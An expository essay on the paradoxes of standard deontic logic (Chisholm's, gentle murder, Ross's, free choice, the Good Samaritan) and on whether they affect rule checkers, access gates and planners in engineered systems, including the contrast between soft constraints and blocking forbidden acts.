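# Do the paradoxes of deontic logic matter for engineering real machine systems?

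## Deontic logic and its paradoxes

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Philosophers developed it to study moral and legal reasoning, and from the late 1980s computer scientists used it to specify databases, access controls and other systems whose users or components can do things they ought not to do. The textbook version has several paradoxes, in which a short set of rules that sounds ordinary leads to a contradiction or to a conclusion nobody would accept. Some engineers and logicians hold that these paradoxes are quirks of one notation and never arise in working systems. Others think rule-based machines go wrong in handling the patterns behind the paradoxes, such as duties that arise after somebody has broken a rule. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of the logic, which is small enough to set out in full.

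### The standard system

A norm is a rule that makes something obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and that its subject can break. In *Deontic Logic*, Hilpinen and McNamara (2012) trace the idea that norms have a logic to medieval philosophers who treated obligation as a kind of necessity and permission as a kind of possibility, and to Leibniz, who understood the permitted as what a good person can do and the obligatory as what a good person must do. Modern deontic logic dates from a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Logicians soon reworked his proposal into what is now called Standard Deontic Logic (SDL).

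SDL starts from ordinary propositional logic, with ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then". The arrow needs watching. In this logic p → q is false only when p is true and q is false, so a conditional whose "if" part is false counts as true whatever follows. To this SDL adds a single operator, O, where Op means "it is obligatory that p". Definitions supply the other two notions:

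- Permission: Pp means ¬O¬p. Something is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory.
- Prohibition: Fp means O¬p. Something is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory.

Two axioms and one rule govern O:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, so is its "then" part.
- D: Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is obligatory together with its opposite.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem of the logic, then Op is a theorem too.

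Necessitation looks strange because it makes every logical truth obligatory, including "either it rains or it doesn't". Von Wright rejected it. Most logicians keep it because it puts SDL in a family of systems whose mathematics they understand well, and few defend it on any other ground. Together with K, it implies a principle that will be important below, usually called inheritance. Under inheritance, whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. If p → q is a theorem, then O(p → q) is a theorem by necessitation, and K then gives Op → Oq.

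Deontic logic is usually interpreted in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Each world has a set of ideal alternatives, worlds in which everything is as the norms require. Op is true in a world when p is true in all of that world's ideal alternatives, Pp when p is true in at least one of them, and Fp when p is true in none. This interpretation makes the axioms easy to check. K holds because if p and p → q are both true in every ideal alternative, then so is q. Necessitation holds because logical truths are true in all worlds, including the ideal ones. D amounts to the assumption that every world has at least one ideal alternative, because p and ¬p cannot both be true in the same world.

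SDL deliberately has no axiom taking Op to p because, unlike what is necessary, what is obligatory may not be true. In the semantics, the actual world need not be among its own ideal alternatives. A specification can therefore state what ought to hold and also record that it does not, which is the logic's main attraction for an engineer.

An older worry is whether norms can be true or false and, if they can't, whether they can take part in logical inference. A common answer distinguishes two uses of the same sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the example "You may park here for one hour." An official who says this may be granting permission, while a passer-by is reporting a permission that already exists, and that report can be true or false. Software that reads a rulebook is mostly reporting existing norms, as the passer-by does, so the worry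 can be set aside for most of what follows.

### The error and the warning

Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, offer four sentences that could come from any technical manual:

- There should be no error.
- If there is an error, there should be a warning.
- If there is no error, there should be no warning.
- There is an error.

Nobody would find these puzzling. They are consistent, and none is redundant. Let e stand for "there is an error" and w for "there is a warning". The first four lines below are one fairly natural encoding in SDL, and the rest follow from them.

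1. O¬e (premise)
2. e → Ow (premise)
3. O(¬e → ¬w) (premise)
4. e (premise)
5. Ow (from 2 and 4)
6. O¬e → O¬w (from 3, by K)
7. O¬w (from 1 and 6)
8. ¬O¬w (from 5, by D)

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. A warning is obligatory because there is an error, and the absence of a warning is obligatory because there ought not to be an error.

Lines 2 and 3 translate two English sentences of the same form, but the O is inside the conditional in line 2 and outside it in line 3. This makes it natural to suspect that the encoding produced the result, and Meyer and colleagues concede that the difference is questionable. But writing both conditionals the same way creates another problem, because one of them then follows from another premise and adds nothing to the set.

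If O is placed outside both conditionals, the warning rule becomes O(e → w). The formula ¬e → (e → w) is a logical truth, since a conditional with a false "if" part is true. By inheritance, the rule against errors, O¬e, therefore yields O(e → w), and a programmer could delete the warning rule without changing anything the logic derives. By the same argument, O¬e yields "it ought to be that if there is an error, then x" for any x, including O(e → ¬w).

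If O is placed inside both conditionals, the rule for error-free operation becomes ¬e → O¬w. This follows from e alone, because a material conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false. The table gives all four combinations.

| "If error, warn" | "If no error, no warning" | Result in SDL |
|---|---|---|
| e → Ow | O(¬e → ¬w) | The set is contradictory |
| O(e → w) | O(¬e → ¬w) | The warning rule follows from O¬e |
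| e → Ow | ¬e → O¬w | The no-warning rule follows from e |
| O(e → w) | ¬e → O¬w | Both rules are redundant |

The two uniform encodings are not equally bad, though redundancy may sound like a logician's complaint. When O is outside both conditionals, K still derives O¬w from O¬e and O(¬e → ¬w). The set is consistent, but it implies that there should be no warning even when an error has occurred, which is the opposite of what the manual was meant to require.

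With O inside both conditionals, the results are correct, since Ow follows from e, and O¬w would follow from ¬e. That may be enough for an engineer, but a subtler problem remains. O¬e and Ow are now both derivable, and obligations can be combined in SDL, so O(¬e ∧ w) follows too. This means there ought to be a warning and no error, which is a false alarm. Logicians call this effect the pragmatic oddity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* discusses it using a broken promise. You ought to keep your promise, but you won't, so you ought to apologise. It then follows in the logic that you ought to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

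### Chisholm's paradox

The example of the error and the warning is a technical version of a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. In his version, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. The uneven encoding comes from Chisholm's wording, which places "ought" differently in the two conditionals. Hilpinen and McNamara note that later writers mostly treat this unevenness as a distraction.

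The sentence that causes the trouble is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when another obligation has been violated. The warning is one, and so is Jones's duty to keep quiet. Such obligations are common in rules for imperfect agents. Contracts state what a party owes after failing to deliver, and nuclear plants have emergency procedures for crews that have already failed to do something they should have done. Meyer and colleagues, following the logician A. J. I. Jones, point out that library regulations have the full structure of Chisholm's example: a borrower shall return the document by the due date, the library shall take disciplinary action if the borrower doesn't, and it takes none if the borrower does.

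The picture of ideal alternatives shows why SDL fails here. Ow is true when every ideal alternative contains a warning, but because O¬e holds, no ideal alternative contains an error. The manual's second rule is about what should happen in worlds that do contain an error, and in particular which of those worlds are less bad. SDL only divides worlds into ideal and not ideal, and does not rank the ones that are not ideal. Hilpinen and McNamara report near-universal agreement that SDL cannot represent contrary-to-duty obligations faithfully, though the many proposed repairs, such as a special operator for conditional obligation, remain in dispute.

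Giving up axiom D doesn't help much, though it is the smallest repair one might try, since the contradiction appears only at line 8. Ow and O¬w would both still be derivable, even though nothing in the four sentences suggests a dilemma about warnings. With K and necessitation in place, such a pair makes everything obligatory, a result called deontic explosion.

### Gentle murder

James Forrester published a shorter and more troublesome puzzle in 1984. It has three premises: Smith ought not to kill Jones; if Smith does kill Jones, he ought to kill him gently; and Smith kills Jones. Let k stand for "Smith kills Jones" and g for "Smith kills Jones gently". Killing gently is a way of killing, so g → k is true, and the logic may take it as a theorem.

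1. O¬k (premise)
2. k → Og (premise)
3. k (premise)
4. Og (from 2 and 3)
5. O(g → k) (from the theorem g → k, by necessitation)
6. Og → Ok (from 5, by K)
7. Ok (from 4 and 6)
8. ¬O¬k (from 7, by D)

Line 8 contradicts line 1. Even without the contradiction, line 7 would be hard to accept, because the only ground for concluding that Smith ought to kill Jones is that he is going to.

This derivation contains only one conditional norm, so the paradox can't be blamed on treating two such norms differently. Moving the O outside the conditional brings back the earlier redundancy, because O¬k implies both O(k → g) and O(k → ¬g), and the second would require Smith to kill brutally if he kills at all. It is also implausible that Smith faces two conflicting duties. The philosopher Héctor-Neri Castañeda called this the deepest paradox of deontic logic, as Joaquin recalls in *The Simplest Solution to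 the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*. Joaquin himself thinks the puzzle is ill-formulated.

With a collision in place of the killing and "at low speed" in place of "gently", the same structure could appear in a vehicle specification that forbids collisions but requires any collision that does happen to be at low speed. A warning can follow an error, so a specification can treat the two as separate events. But a low-speed collision is itself an instance of the forbidden act. The low speed is a property of the collision, so the duty cannot be moved to a later time.

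### Ross, free choice and the Good Samaritan

Three older puzzles need no broken rule in their premises. Alf Ross, a Danish legal philosopher, argued in 1941 that the command "Post the letter!" does not give us "Post the letter or burn it!", as Danielsson (2008), in *Alf Ross igen*, recounts. In SDL the corresponding inference is valid:

Om → O(m ∨ b)

If you ought to mail the letter, you ought to mail it or burn it. This follows from one application of inheritance, since m → (m ∨ b) is a logical truth. The result sounds wrong because it suggests that someone who burns the letter has at least met one of two obligations.

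Defenders of SDL reply that the conclusion is true but misleading to assert, as it would be to tell a friend that your keys are in the kitchen or on the moon when you know they are in the kitchen. This reply is somewhat convincing, because Om still holds alongside the weaker formula, and burning the letter still violates Om. A system would burn the letter only if it lost or ignored Om and acted on the disjunction alone.

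Free-choice permission goes wrong in the other direction, because here SDL proves too little. Told "You may have cake or ice cream", most people conclude that they may have cake and that they may have ice cream, with the choice left to them. The formula for that step is

P(c ∨ i) → (Pc ∧ Pi)

and it is not a theorem. SDL gives only the weaker conclusion that at least one of the two is permitted. Adding the formula as a new axiom is disastrous, and the proof takes two steps. SDL already has Pp → P(p ∨ q), for any q, because whatever is permitted is permitted under a vaguer description. The new axiom takes P(p ∨ q) to Pq. So if anything is permitted, everything is. It gets worse: suppose some p is obligatory. By D it is also permitted, hence ¬p is permitted as well, and P¬p just means that p is not obligatory after all. One plausible axiom about cake has abolished every obligation in the system.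 Some logicians conclude that "permitted" has two senses, a weak one (no norm forbids it) and a stronger one that offers a choice. Others would simply write Pc ∧ Pi when that is what the speaker means.

Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan, from 1958, returns to inheritance. Smith has been the victim of a robbery, and Jones ought to help him. Write h for "Jones helps Smith" and r for "Smith has been robbed". Then "Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed" becomes O(h ∧ r), and SDL contains the theorem

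O(h ∧ r) → Or

so Smith's robbery was obligatory. Medieval authors knew the pattern. In the twelfth century Peter of Poitiers observed that repenting of a sin implies being guilty of it, though someone who wills to repent does not thereby will to be guilty. Lennart Åqvist's variant from 1967 is closer to the business of monitoring. If robbers are in the bank, the guard ought to know it. Knowledge implies truth, since nobody can know what is false, and so by inheritance the robbers ought to be in the bank. Substitute an intrusion detector for the guard and a network for the bank, and the formula requires the intrusion.

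In the Good Samaritan paradox, an author can avoid the conclusion that the robbery is obligatory by writing r ∧ Oh, which states the robbery as a fact and makes only the help a duty. This doesn't work for Åqvist's case, because the guard's duty is to know that the wrong is occurring, so the wrong cannot be moved outside the obligation.

A blunter remedy is to reject inheritance altogether. That would block the proofs given here for Ross, the Good Samaritan and gentle murder, but Danielsson remarks that little of von Wright's logic survives without the principle, and suggests that this may explain why so many people have worked so hard to make Ross's inference sound natural. Ordinary planning also relies on something like inheritance. For example, a person who ought to attend a meeting in London ought normally to travel there. Rejecting inheritance would also leave Chisholm's contradiction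 in place, because its derivation uses K and D but not necessitation.

### What rules do in machines

Whether the paradoxes cause trouble in practice depends on what a program does with its rules. McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction* to an anthology on deontic logic surveys uses in computing that fall into roughly three kinds.

One is checking a log of loans, payments or procedural steps and reporting which norms somebody has broken. McNamara and Prakken describe an electronic meeting in which the software records procedural violations but doesn't prevent them, because meetings often go better with a few small ones. A checker works after the fact, so it regularly has to handle contrary-to-duty obligations. It has to treat "there is an error" as an ordinary entry, and it has to distinguish an error with a warning from an error without one, because the missing warning is an additional violation.

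A program that gates actions, by contrast, decides whether a user may read, write or delete a file before the request takes effect. If the gate works and covers every route, the forbidden deletion never happens, so duties that depend on it never apply. The gate needs a definite answer about permission before anything happens. Its difficulties are more likely to come from loosely worded permissions, such as "you may have cake or ice cream", or from one rule permitting a request that another forbids.

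The remaining job is guiding a plan, where a system uses its norms to choose its next steps, including what to do after something has gone wrong. McNamara and Prakken mention fault-tolerant systems, whose designers know they cannot exclude every failure and use deontic logic to specify the corrective action. A planner needs to derive Ow (the warning ought to sound) from the fact that there is an error and then act on it, rather than only report that the actual state is not ideal. Given the encoding with O outside both conditionals, it would derive O¬w and look for a way to keep the warning from sounding.

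## The argument that the paradoxes are artefacts of the notation

It makes sense to judge the paradoxes by their effect on a system's outputs. A paradox matters if it can make the system give a wrong verdict, take a wrong action or raise a wrong alert, where "wrong" means contrary to what the people who wrote the rules meant. For example, a planner does harm if it tries to silence a warning because there ought to have been no error. Proving "mail the letter or burn it" may be harmless if the formula is never used outside the proof. Missing outputs count as well. If a notation cannot express some rule, the system will misjudge the cases its writers had in mind, even if no strange theorem appears.

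The case for ignoring the whole subject is short:

1. The paradoxes are consequences of the axioms of SDL.
2. Working systems do not compute the consequences of SDL.
3. Therefore no output of a working system depends on a paradox.

### Systems that never used the logic

There is good evidence for premise 2, some of it old. In 1987 Richard Susskind, a specialist in computers and law, wrote that the need for deontic logic in a legal inference engine "would seem beyond dispute". By the following year he and Philip Capper had built the Latent Damage Adviser, which guides lawyers through a difficult statute using nothing stronger than propositional logic. Capper was an acknowledged expert on that statute, and the system's answers sometimes surprised him, but on reflection he found them right. *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems* (Bench-Capon 1989) discusses it alongside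 a program that forecast retirement pensions for the UK Department of Social Security. That program also used only propositional logic. It served an operation with more than 300,000 cases a year and paid back its development cost in less than a year.

Bench-Capon attributes this success to the user's position. A clerk who applies pension law can neither change it nor properly go against it, so the clerk can treat whatever the law requires as fact. Deontic notions become interesting when somebody departs from the rules, and in his account they become critical for senior adjudicators, who must choose between conflicting legal principles. This explanation also limits what the example can prove. A pension forecast applies definitions to a work history, and the designers left the awkward cases, people who had worked abroad, to human staff. As he describes it, the task doesn't involve any duty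 that arises because somebody has broken another.

More recent authors do use deontic notions, but they choose which consequences to keep. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) gives up on a comprehensive theory and seeks a small fragment that is enough for practical decision support. In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues write obligations in answer set programming, a rule language whose solver searches for consistent sets of conclusions. An obligation becomes a constraint that rules out any candidate world in which the duty is unmet, and they report that the paradoxes then disappear.

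Premise 1 is weaker than it looks, because SDL is not the only logic with these paradoxes. Meyer and colleagues trace most of the paradoxes they list to K and necessitation, so any logic that treats obligation as an ordinary kind of necessity will have them. Some rule-based reasoners also contain a version of inheritance. Robaldo and Liga's *On the interplay between entailments among obligations and their violations* finds one in defeasible deontic logic, a rule language for law in which stronger rules can defeat weaker ones and for which automated reasoners exist. If the legal code counts bicycles as vehicles, an obligation to buy a bicycle yields an obligation to buy a vehicle. An engineer who avoids SDL may therefore still face the inference behind Ross's paradox, and has to ask what it would do in their system.

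### Ross's letter in a mail room

Suppose a mail-room robot ought to mail a letter, Om, and its software derives the duty to mail or burn it, O(m ∨ b). The original duty remains, so a checker still reports a breach if the robot burns the letter, and a planner still has to mail it. The same holds for any duty derived by inheritance. If q follows from p, every course of action that makes p true also makes q true, so adding Oq to Op never changes whether a course of action complies with every duty.

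Meyer and colleagues leave Ross's inference valid in their logic of action, and their definitions show why it can be harmless. An action is obligatory in that logic if not doing it leads to a state of violation. O(m ∨ b) then means that someone who neither mails nor burns the letter ends up in violation. This is true, since that person hasn't mailed it, and it doesn't imply that burning the letter is enough to avoid violation.

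An actual encoding points to a different source of danger, the omission of ordinary facts. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) also uses answer set programming, but it writes duties as weak constraints, which a solution may break at a penalty. Its program for Ross's example has two optimal solutions. Both contain the duty to mail the letter and neither contains a duty to burn it, so the program avoids Ross's conclusion. In one of them, however, the agent still burns the letter, because the program doesn't include the fact that a letter cannot be both burned and mailed. Once the programmer adds that fact, the solution with the burning disappears.

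The derived duty can do harm only if it becomes separated from the original. Suppose one program reads the regulations and sends tasks to a second program, which drives the robot. If only O(m ∨ b) arrives, and the furnace is closer than the postbox, the robot burns the letter and records the duty as fulfilled. Nobody would design such an interface on purpose, but programs do filter and summarise what they pass on, and a summary of a duty can easily be weaker than the duty itself.

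The separation can also happen over time, inside a single program. Suppose a planner deletes duties it can no longer meet. When the post office closes, it deletes Om but keeps O(m ∨ b), which it can now satisfy only by burning the letter. Van der Torre's *Reasoning about Obligations* (1997) objects to Ross's inference on similar grounds. If someone tells you to buy pears and the shop has run out, you have nothing left to do. If they then tell you to buy apples or pears, you have to buy apples. (The text mixes up the fruits here, but the argument is clear.) The second instruction changes what you have to do, so the first did not already contain it. A program can avoid the problem by recording which premises each conclusion came from and deleting the conclusion along with them.

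### Counting breaches

Derived duties are more troublesome in systems that count or price violations. Robaldo and Liga hypothesise that every legal obligation carries a penalty for breaking it. If John ought to pay £100 in cash, then by inheritance he ought to pay £100. They can find no sensible answer to what he owes for breaking the more general duty if he pays nothing, and conclude that such duties should never go on the list of tasks for which a person is liable. Ross's inference would make that list absurdly long. Someone who leaves the letter on the desk breaks O(m ∨ x) for every x that he also fails to do, and a program that fined him for each violation would never finish issuing fines.

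Their own software infers only equivalent duties and applies one penalty to each group of equivalent duties. In their example, a landlord accepts either £100 or €118 as the rent, so a tenant who pays neither has broken a single duty that can be described in two ways.

Counting can also distort a choice between imperfect plans. *A semantics for obligations* (2008) replaces the burning with an independent duty, so that you ought to post the letter and you ought to water the plants. Inheritance then gives a duty to post the letter or *not* water the plants. Suppose posting has become impossible, and a planner chooses the course of action that breaks the fewest duties. If it counts only the two original duties, watering the plants breaks one and neglecting them breaks two, so the planner waters them. If it counts everything that SDL derives from them, it has eight duties about posting and watering,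 with logically equivalent formulas counted as one. Any outcome that breaks at least one of the original duties breaks exactly four of these eight, so the planner no longer has a reason to water the plants.

This tie comes from the structure of SDL. The derived duties are all the propositions that hold in every ideal world, and exactly half of them are false in any given non-ideal world. Once the list is closed under inheritance, a count of violations therefore can't distinguish a small failure from a large one. The fix is easy, since a planner can count only the rules as written, but an engineer has to know to apply it.

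Legal reasoning offers what looks like another harmful case, though it isn't obvious that inheritance is to blame. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, consider a ban on camping in public streets at any time, together with a norm that permits camping on Tuesdays. By inheritance the ban yields a ban for Tuesdays, which contradicts the permission. They suggest treating inheritance as a default that a more specific norm can defeat. But a checker that derived nothing, and only compared Tuesday's camper with the general ban, would also report a breach, because it has no way to let the permission override the ban.

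### "Or" in access rules

Free-choice permission can cause errors more easily. A programmer might encode the rule "Auditors may read or export the file" literally as P(r ∨ x). In SDL, this formula implies only that at least one of the two actions is permitted. A gate that refuses every request it cannot prove is permitted will therefore wrongly refuse both an auditor's request to read the file and the same auditor's request to export it.

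Adding the free-choice principle as an axiom permits too much, since permission to read then implies permission to delete. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, show that this happens in any logic that combines the principle with inheritance for permissions, which requires much less than SDL. In a restaurant, permission to order soup would cancel the duty to pay the bill. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, derive a permission not to pay the bill from the unrestricted principle, and they too respond by restricting it.

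An access list with separate entries for reading and exporting doesn't need the principle, so the dismissive argument seems right there. But some rules offer a choice where taking one option rules out the other. Governatori and Rotolo give the example of an online shop. A customer whose clothes don't fit may exchange them or keep them and take a small refund, but not both. A customer who is permitted to exchange an item and does so must return it in the original packaging.

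If the system has only the permission to exchange *or* take the refund, it cannot derive that the exchange is permitted. The packaging rule depends on that permission, so it never applies, and a checker would accept an item returned in a carrier bag. Unrestricted free choice creates a conflict instead, because once the customer chooses the exchange, the shop's policy forbids the refund while the axiom permits it.

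Their repair applies only to strong permission, which in their sense requires a norm that explicitly allows the action and not just the absence of a ban. They replace the free-choice principle with two guarded ones:

- If p or q is strongly permitted and p is forbidden, then q is strongly permitted.
- If p or q is strongly permitted and neither is forbidden, then each is strongly permitted.

They also give up inheritance for strong permission, and this blocks the explosion at its first step. In the shop example, choosing the exchange makes the refund forbidden. The first guarded principle then yields permission to exchange, and the packaging rule applies as it should. So free-choice permission can produce wrong verdicts in both directions, but only if somebody encodes "or" without asking what the author meant.

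### Four confusions

Meyer and Dignum (1994), in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic Revisited*, asked in their subtitle whether computer scientists should be bothered by the concerns of philosophers. The later paper with Wieringa gives a fairly definite answer. Meyer and colleagues claim that all the deontic paradoxes in the literature are harmless except those involving contrary-to-duty obligations. They put at least part of the trouble down to four confusions:

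- People confuse what ought to be the case with what somebody ought to do. "There should be no error" describes a state, while "the operator should reset the pump" prescribes an action, and Meyer and colleagues want different logics for the two.
- People read the logical signs for "and", "or" and "if" as though they were the English words.
- People confuse the ideal with the actual, and make too much of perfect alternative worlds. In reality norms can conflict.
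- People expect a logic for a particular application to solve the problems of ethics in general.

They advise reading Op as "ideally, p" when specifying a system, using the connectives in their formal sense, and translating carefully from English. SDL is then good enough for stating what should hold in a system's states, although Chisholm's paradox remains. Ross's inference becomes the trivial truth that a letter mailed in every ideal world is mailed or burnt in every ideal world. The Good Samaritan conclusion still sounds bad, but under this reading the fault lies in the premise, since nobody thinks an ideal world contains a robbery for Jones to respond to.

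Most of this argument passes the output test. Its diagnosis of "or" fits the auditors' case exactly, but careful translation shifts the difficulty from the logic to the person entering the rules, who may never have heard of free-choice permission. Calling Ross's inference "harmless" slightly understates its effect on penalties and the ranking of plans.

The exception for contrary-to-duty obligations is also wider than it may seem. It can cover Åqvist's puzzle about the guard who ought to know that robbers are in the bank, even though that puzzle appears to be about knowledge. There ought to be no robbers in the bank, so the guard's duty arises only because somebody has broken a rule. Once the specification includes the ban on robbery, it has the structure that Meyer and colleagues themselves regard as dangerous, and the same applies to an intrusion detector.

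### Paradoxes as test cases

Van der Torre defends the paradoxes as tests of whether a logic succeeds, and compares them to experiments in physics. He argues that each small example represents a large class of cases with the same structure. A rule against eating with your fingers unless the dish is asparagus has the same form as a rule against killing unless a patient is terminally ill and in terrible pain. Forrester's gentle murder has the same form as a rule that forbids fences but requires any fence to be white, and a rule that forbids children to cycle in the street but requires those who do to keep left. Hatschka and colleagues also call the paradoxes sanity checks, while granting that many of them are not strictly paradoxes.

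An engineer might reply that people's intuitions about such sentences differ, so nobody knows which result counts as a pass. Van der Torre concedes that intuitions are the most problematic way to judge a logic, and says that the right answer to a puzzle is often somewhere between yes and no. In his example, somebody tells you to buy apples or pears, and then tells you not to buy apples. It seems to follow that you ought to buy pears, and many deontic logics accept the inference, but he rejects it.

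The derived duty to buy pears causes no problem as long as the shopper obeys. If the shopper disobeys and buys apples, only one of the original instructions is breached, the one against buying apples, because the instruction to buy apples or pears has been met. But if the system has stored "buy pears" as a further duty, it reports a second breach, and a planner may send the shopper back to the shop.

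The shopping example is also closer to Chisholm's paradox than it looks. Let a stand for buying apples and p for buying pears. "Apples or pears" is logically equivalent to "if not apples, then pears", so in SDL, O¬a and O(¬a → p) imply Op. The same inference leads from O¬e and O(¬e → ¬w) to O¬w in the example of the error and the warning. An engineer who dismisses the shopping list as a toy and lets a planner reason this way about groceries has also accepted the step that leads the planner to suppress the warning. The small example therefore shows in advance which inputs will cause trouble in the large one. This seems to be the best argument for van der Torre's position, and it doesn't depend on intuitions about English.

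### The rules remain when the logic goes

In SDL the four sentences about errors and warnings are either contradictory or redundant. That result belongs to the notation, and an engineer can leave it behind by choosing another. The sentences themselves came from a specification, though, and Meyer and colleagues call it "absolutely imperative" to be able to specify situations of this kind. Whatever the notation, the system has to give certain verdicts:

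| Error? | Warning? | Breaches to report |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None |
| No | Yes | The false alarm |
| Yes | Yes | The error |
| Yes | No | The error and the missing warning |

The table contains no deontic operator, and a very simple program can reproduce all four rows. The program treats the rules as the plain conditions ¬e, e → w and ¬e → ¬w, evaluates each one separately against a finished record, and reports those that are false. This supports the dismissive argument, and it probably explains why Chisholm's paradox never arises in many modest checkers.

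But the program succeeds because it does very little. It doesn't derive one duty from another, it has a record of whether the warning sounded before it gives a verdict, and it simply reports any condition that is false. If it instead requires all three conditions to hold together, it rejects both records that contain an error and no longer distinguishes them. If it has to act while the error is still unfolding, it must determine which conditions still call for action, and if it reasons from ¬e and ¬e → ¬w, it will keep the warning silent. Linear temporal logic, which software engineers use to verify sequences of events and which has no operator for obligation, also has difficulties with rules of this kind, as the discussion of business processes will show.

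A change of notation can also make a distinction harder to see without removing it. In the encoding by Gupta and colleagues, "it ought to be that if p, then q" and "if p, it ought to be that q" become the same line of code. They explain that one still evaluates p in the ideal world for the first sentence and in the actual world for the second. SDL marked that difference with the position of the O, but in this encoding the programmer has to keep track of it. A program that checks for the error only in ideal worlds will never find one to warn about.

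## Rules that can be broken and constraints that cannot

Chisholm's contradiction needs all four sentences about errors and warnings. Without "There is an error", the other three are consistent even in SDL. Gentle murder likewise causes no contradiction until somebody commits a murder. This suggests we can also avoid the paradoxes by keeping the notation and changing the machine. If the machine can never break a rule, no contrary-to-duty obligation ever applies to it, so nobody has to work out how to reason with one.

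If a designer prevents every breach of the rules, the machine can treat whatever the rules require as fact, as Bench-Capon's pension clerk can with the law.

### Hard and soft constraints

Meyer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of constraint on a database. A hard constraint must hold in the data because it cannot be broken in the real world. A person's age never decreases, for example, so a record of an employee getting younger is wrong and the database should reject it. A soft constraint ought to hold but can be broken. Salaries should not fall, bank balances should not go below zero, and borrowers should return books within three weeks. If an employee's salary does fall, the database must be able to store the entry and mark it as a violation rather than reject it.

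A program that acts on the world can be designed either to prevent a breach of the rules or to respond to one. According to Herrestad (1996), in *Is modal logic necessary or to be desired for expert systems*, the logician Andrew Jones and the computer scientist Marek Sergot call prevention "regimentation". Suppose a library limits how many books each person may borrow. One program tells the librarian that a borrower has reached her limit and lets the librarian decide what to do. A regimented program refuses to register the loan. Policy engines that deny requests work on the same principle, as do the "shields" that some engineers put around learning agents.

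### Where blocking works and where it fails

Blocking works well when the program performs the forbidden act and has the relevant facts when the request arrives. A cash machine that can check the balance can refuse to pay out more than the account holds. This prevents overdrafts through the machine, so the bank needs no rule about what the machine should do after overpaying. The refusal must also be permissible. If the bank owes the customer the money, refusing to pay is itself a breach.

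The library's program can block the registration of a loan, but it can't stop the librarian from handing over the book. If the limit is six and the librarian lends a seventh, the database still shows six. The hard constraint keeps the database within the rules but makes it inaccurate, and the library loses track of a book.

When a borrower must return a book by a deadline, the program has no request to refuse, because the borrower breaks the duty by doing nothing. If the program itself must act by a deadline, it can schedule the act in advance, but success may still depend on the network or on whoever supplies the data. A designer could also build a model of the library that excludes every history with a missed deadline, but that model would be useless for deciding what to do about late borrowers. The library can refuse further loans until the book is returned, but only after the deadline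 has been missed.

Other people's acts are even harder to block. Meyer and colleagues point out that a library cannot control its borrowers, and they give a more complex example from overseas trade. A seller hands goods to a carrier and receives a bill of lading, the document that proves ownership of them. The seller then sends the bill to a bank, which pays the seller. Two constraints protect the parties. If the bank has the bill, the seller ought to have the money, and if the seller has the money, the bank ought to have the bill.

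These two rules would stop the sale if they were hard constraints, because neither party could move first. Treating them as soft constraints lets the sale proceed, since sending the bill then creates a temporary violation during which the bank has a duty to pay. A single database could avoid the violation by making both changes together or not at all, but two firms exchanging a paper document can't.

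Faults mean that the problem can still arise inside the machine. Herrestad reports that Jones and Sergot point out that hardware and software fail often enough for designers to need requirements that apply when a program has not met its primary ones. The gate that blocks forbidden acts can also fail. Suppose the specification of a payment system forbids overdrafts and requires the system to freeze the account if one goes through anyway. The second requirement is a contrary-to-duty obligation that applies when the machine itself has broken the rule.

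Sometimes people also don't want perfect enforcement. A borrower may have a good reason to exceed her allowance, and the librarian may prefer breaking the rule to being overruled by "that damned computer". The library could add an override button, but it would then need rules for loans over the limit. In Herrestad's example, the librarian puts a green note in normal loans, warning of a four-week limit. A book over the allowance gets a red note with a two-week limit, and no green one. These rules have Chisholm's structure when combined with the rule against exceeding the allowance and the fact that somebody has exceeded it. With the uneven encoding used for the error and the warning, SDL derives both that the librarian ought to insert the green note and that she ought not to.

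### Jones and Sergot's thesis

In *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems* (1995), Jones and Sergot use the library regulations at Imperial College to explain when these difficulties call for deontic logic. They argue that designers can no longer ignore deontic logic, "in some form or other", once they have to state both how things should be and how they are, and keep the two apart. They apply this argument to programs that represent law and to the specification of computer systems in general.

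The thesis is conditional, so it is compatible with considerable scepticism. Herrestad reports that Jones and Sergot agree with Bench-Capon that a system needs no deontic logic if violation is impossible. They dispute the dismissive argument mainly over how often violation is impossible.

One of the best examples for the sceptics comes from a paper Sergot himself co-wrote. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into rules that an extended version of the programming language Prolog could run. Sadri, then a student, did the translation in two months without expert legal help. Under a typical rule, a person acquires citizenship at birth if they were born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force and a parent was a citizen or settled there. The program has no operator for obligation or permission.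 Where the Act lets the Secretary of State relax a time limit, the program has a second rule with the extra condition that the Secretary has decided to do so.

These rules are definitions, which nobody can violate. Someone who doesn't satisfy one is not a citizen under that rule. *Normative Systems* makes the broader claim that systems of norms can exist without deontic concepts, and most of the Nationality Act seems to support this. But the untranslated pages consist mostly of amendments to other Acts, repeals, discretionary decisions, and offences with the proceedings that follow them. The program didn't need the offences to decide who is a citizen, so we can learn little from its success about how to represent them.

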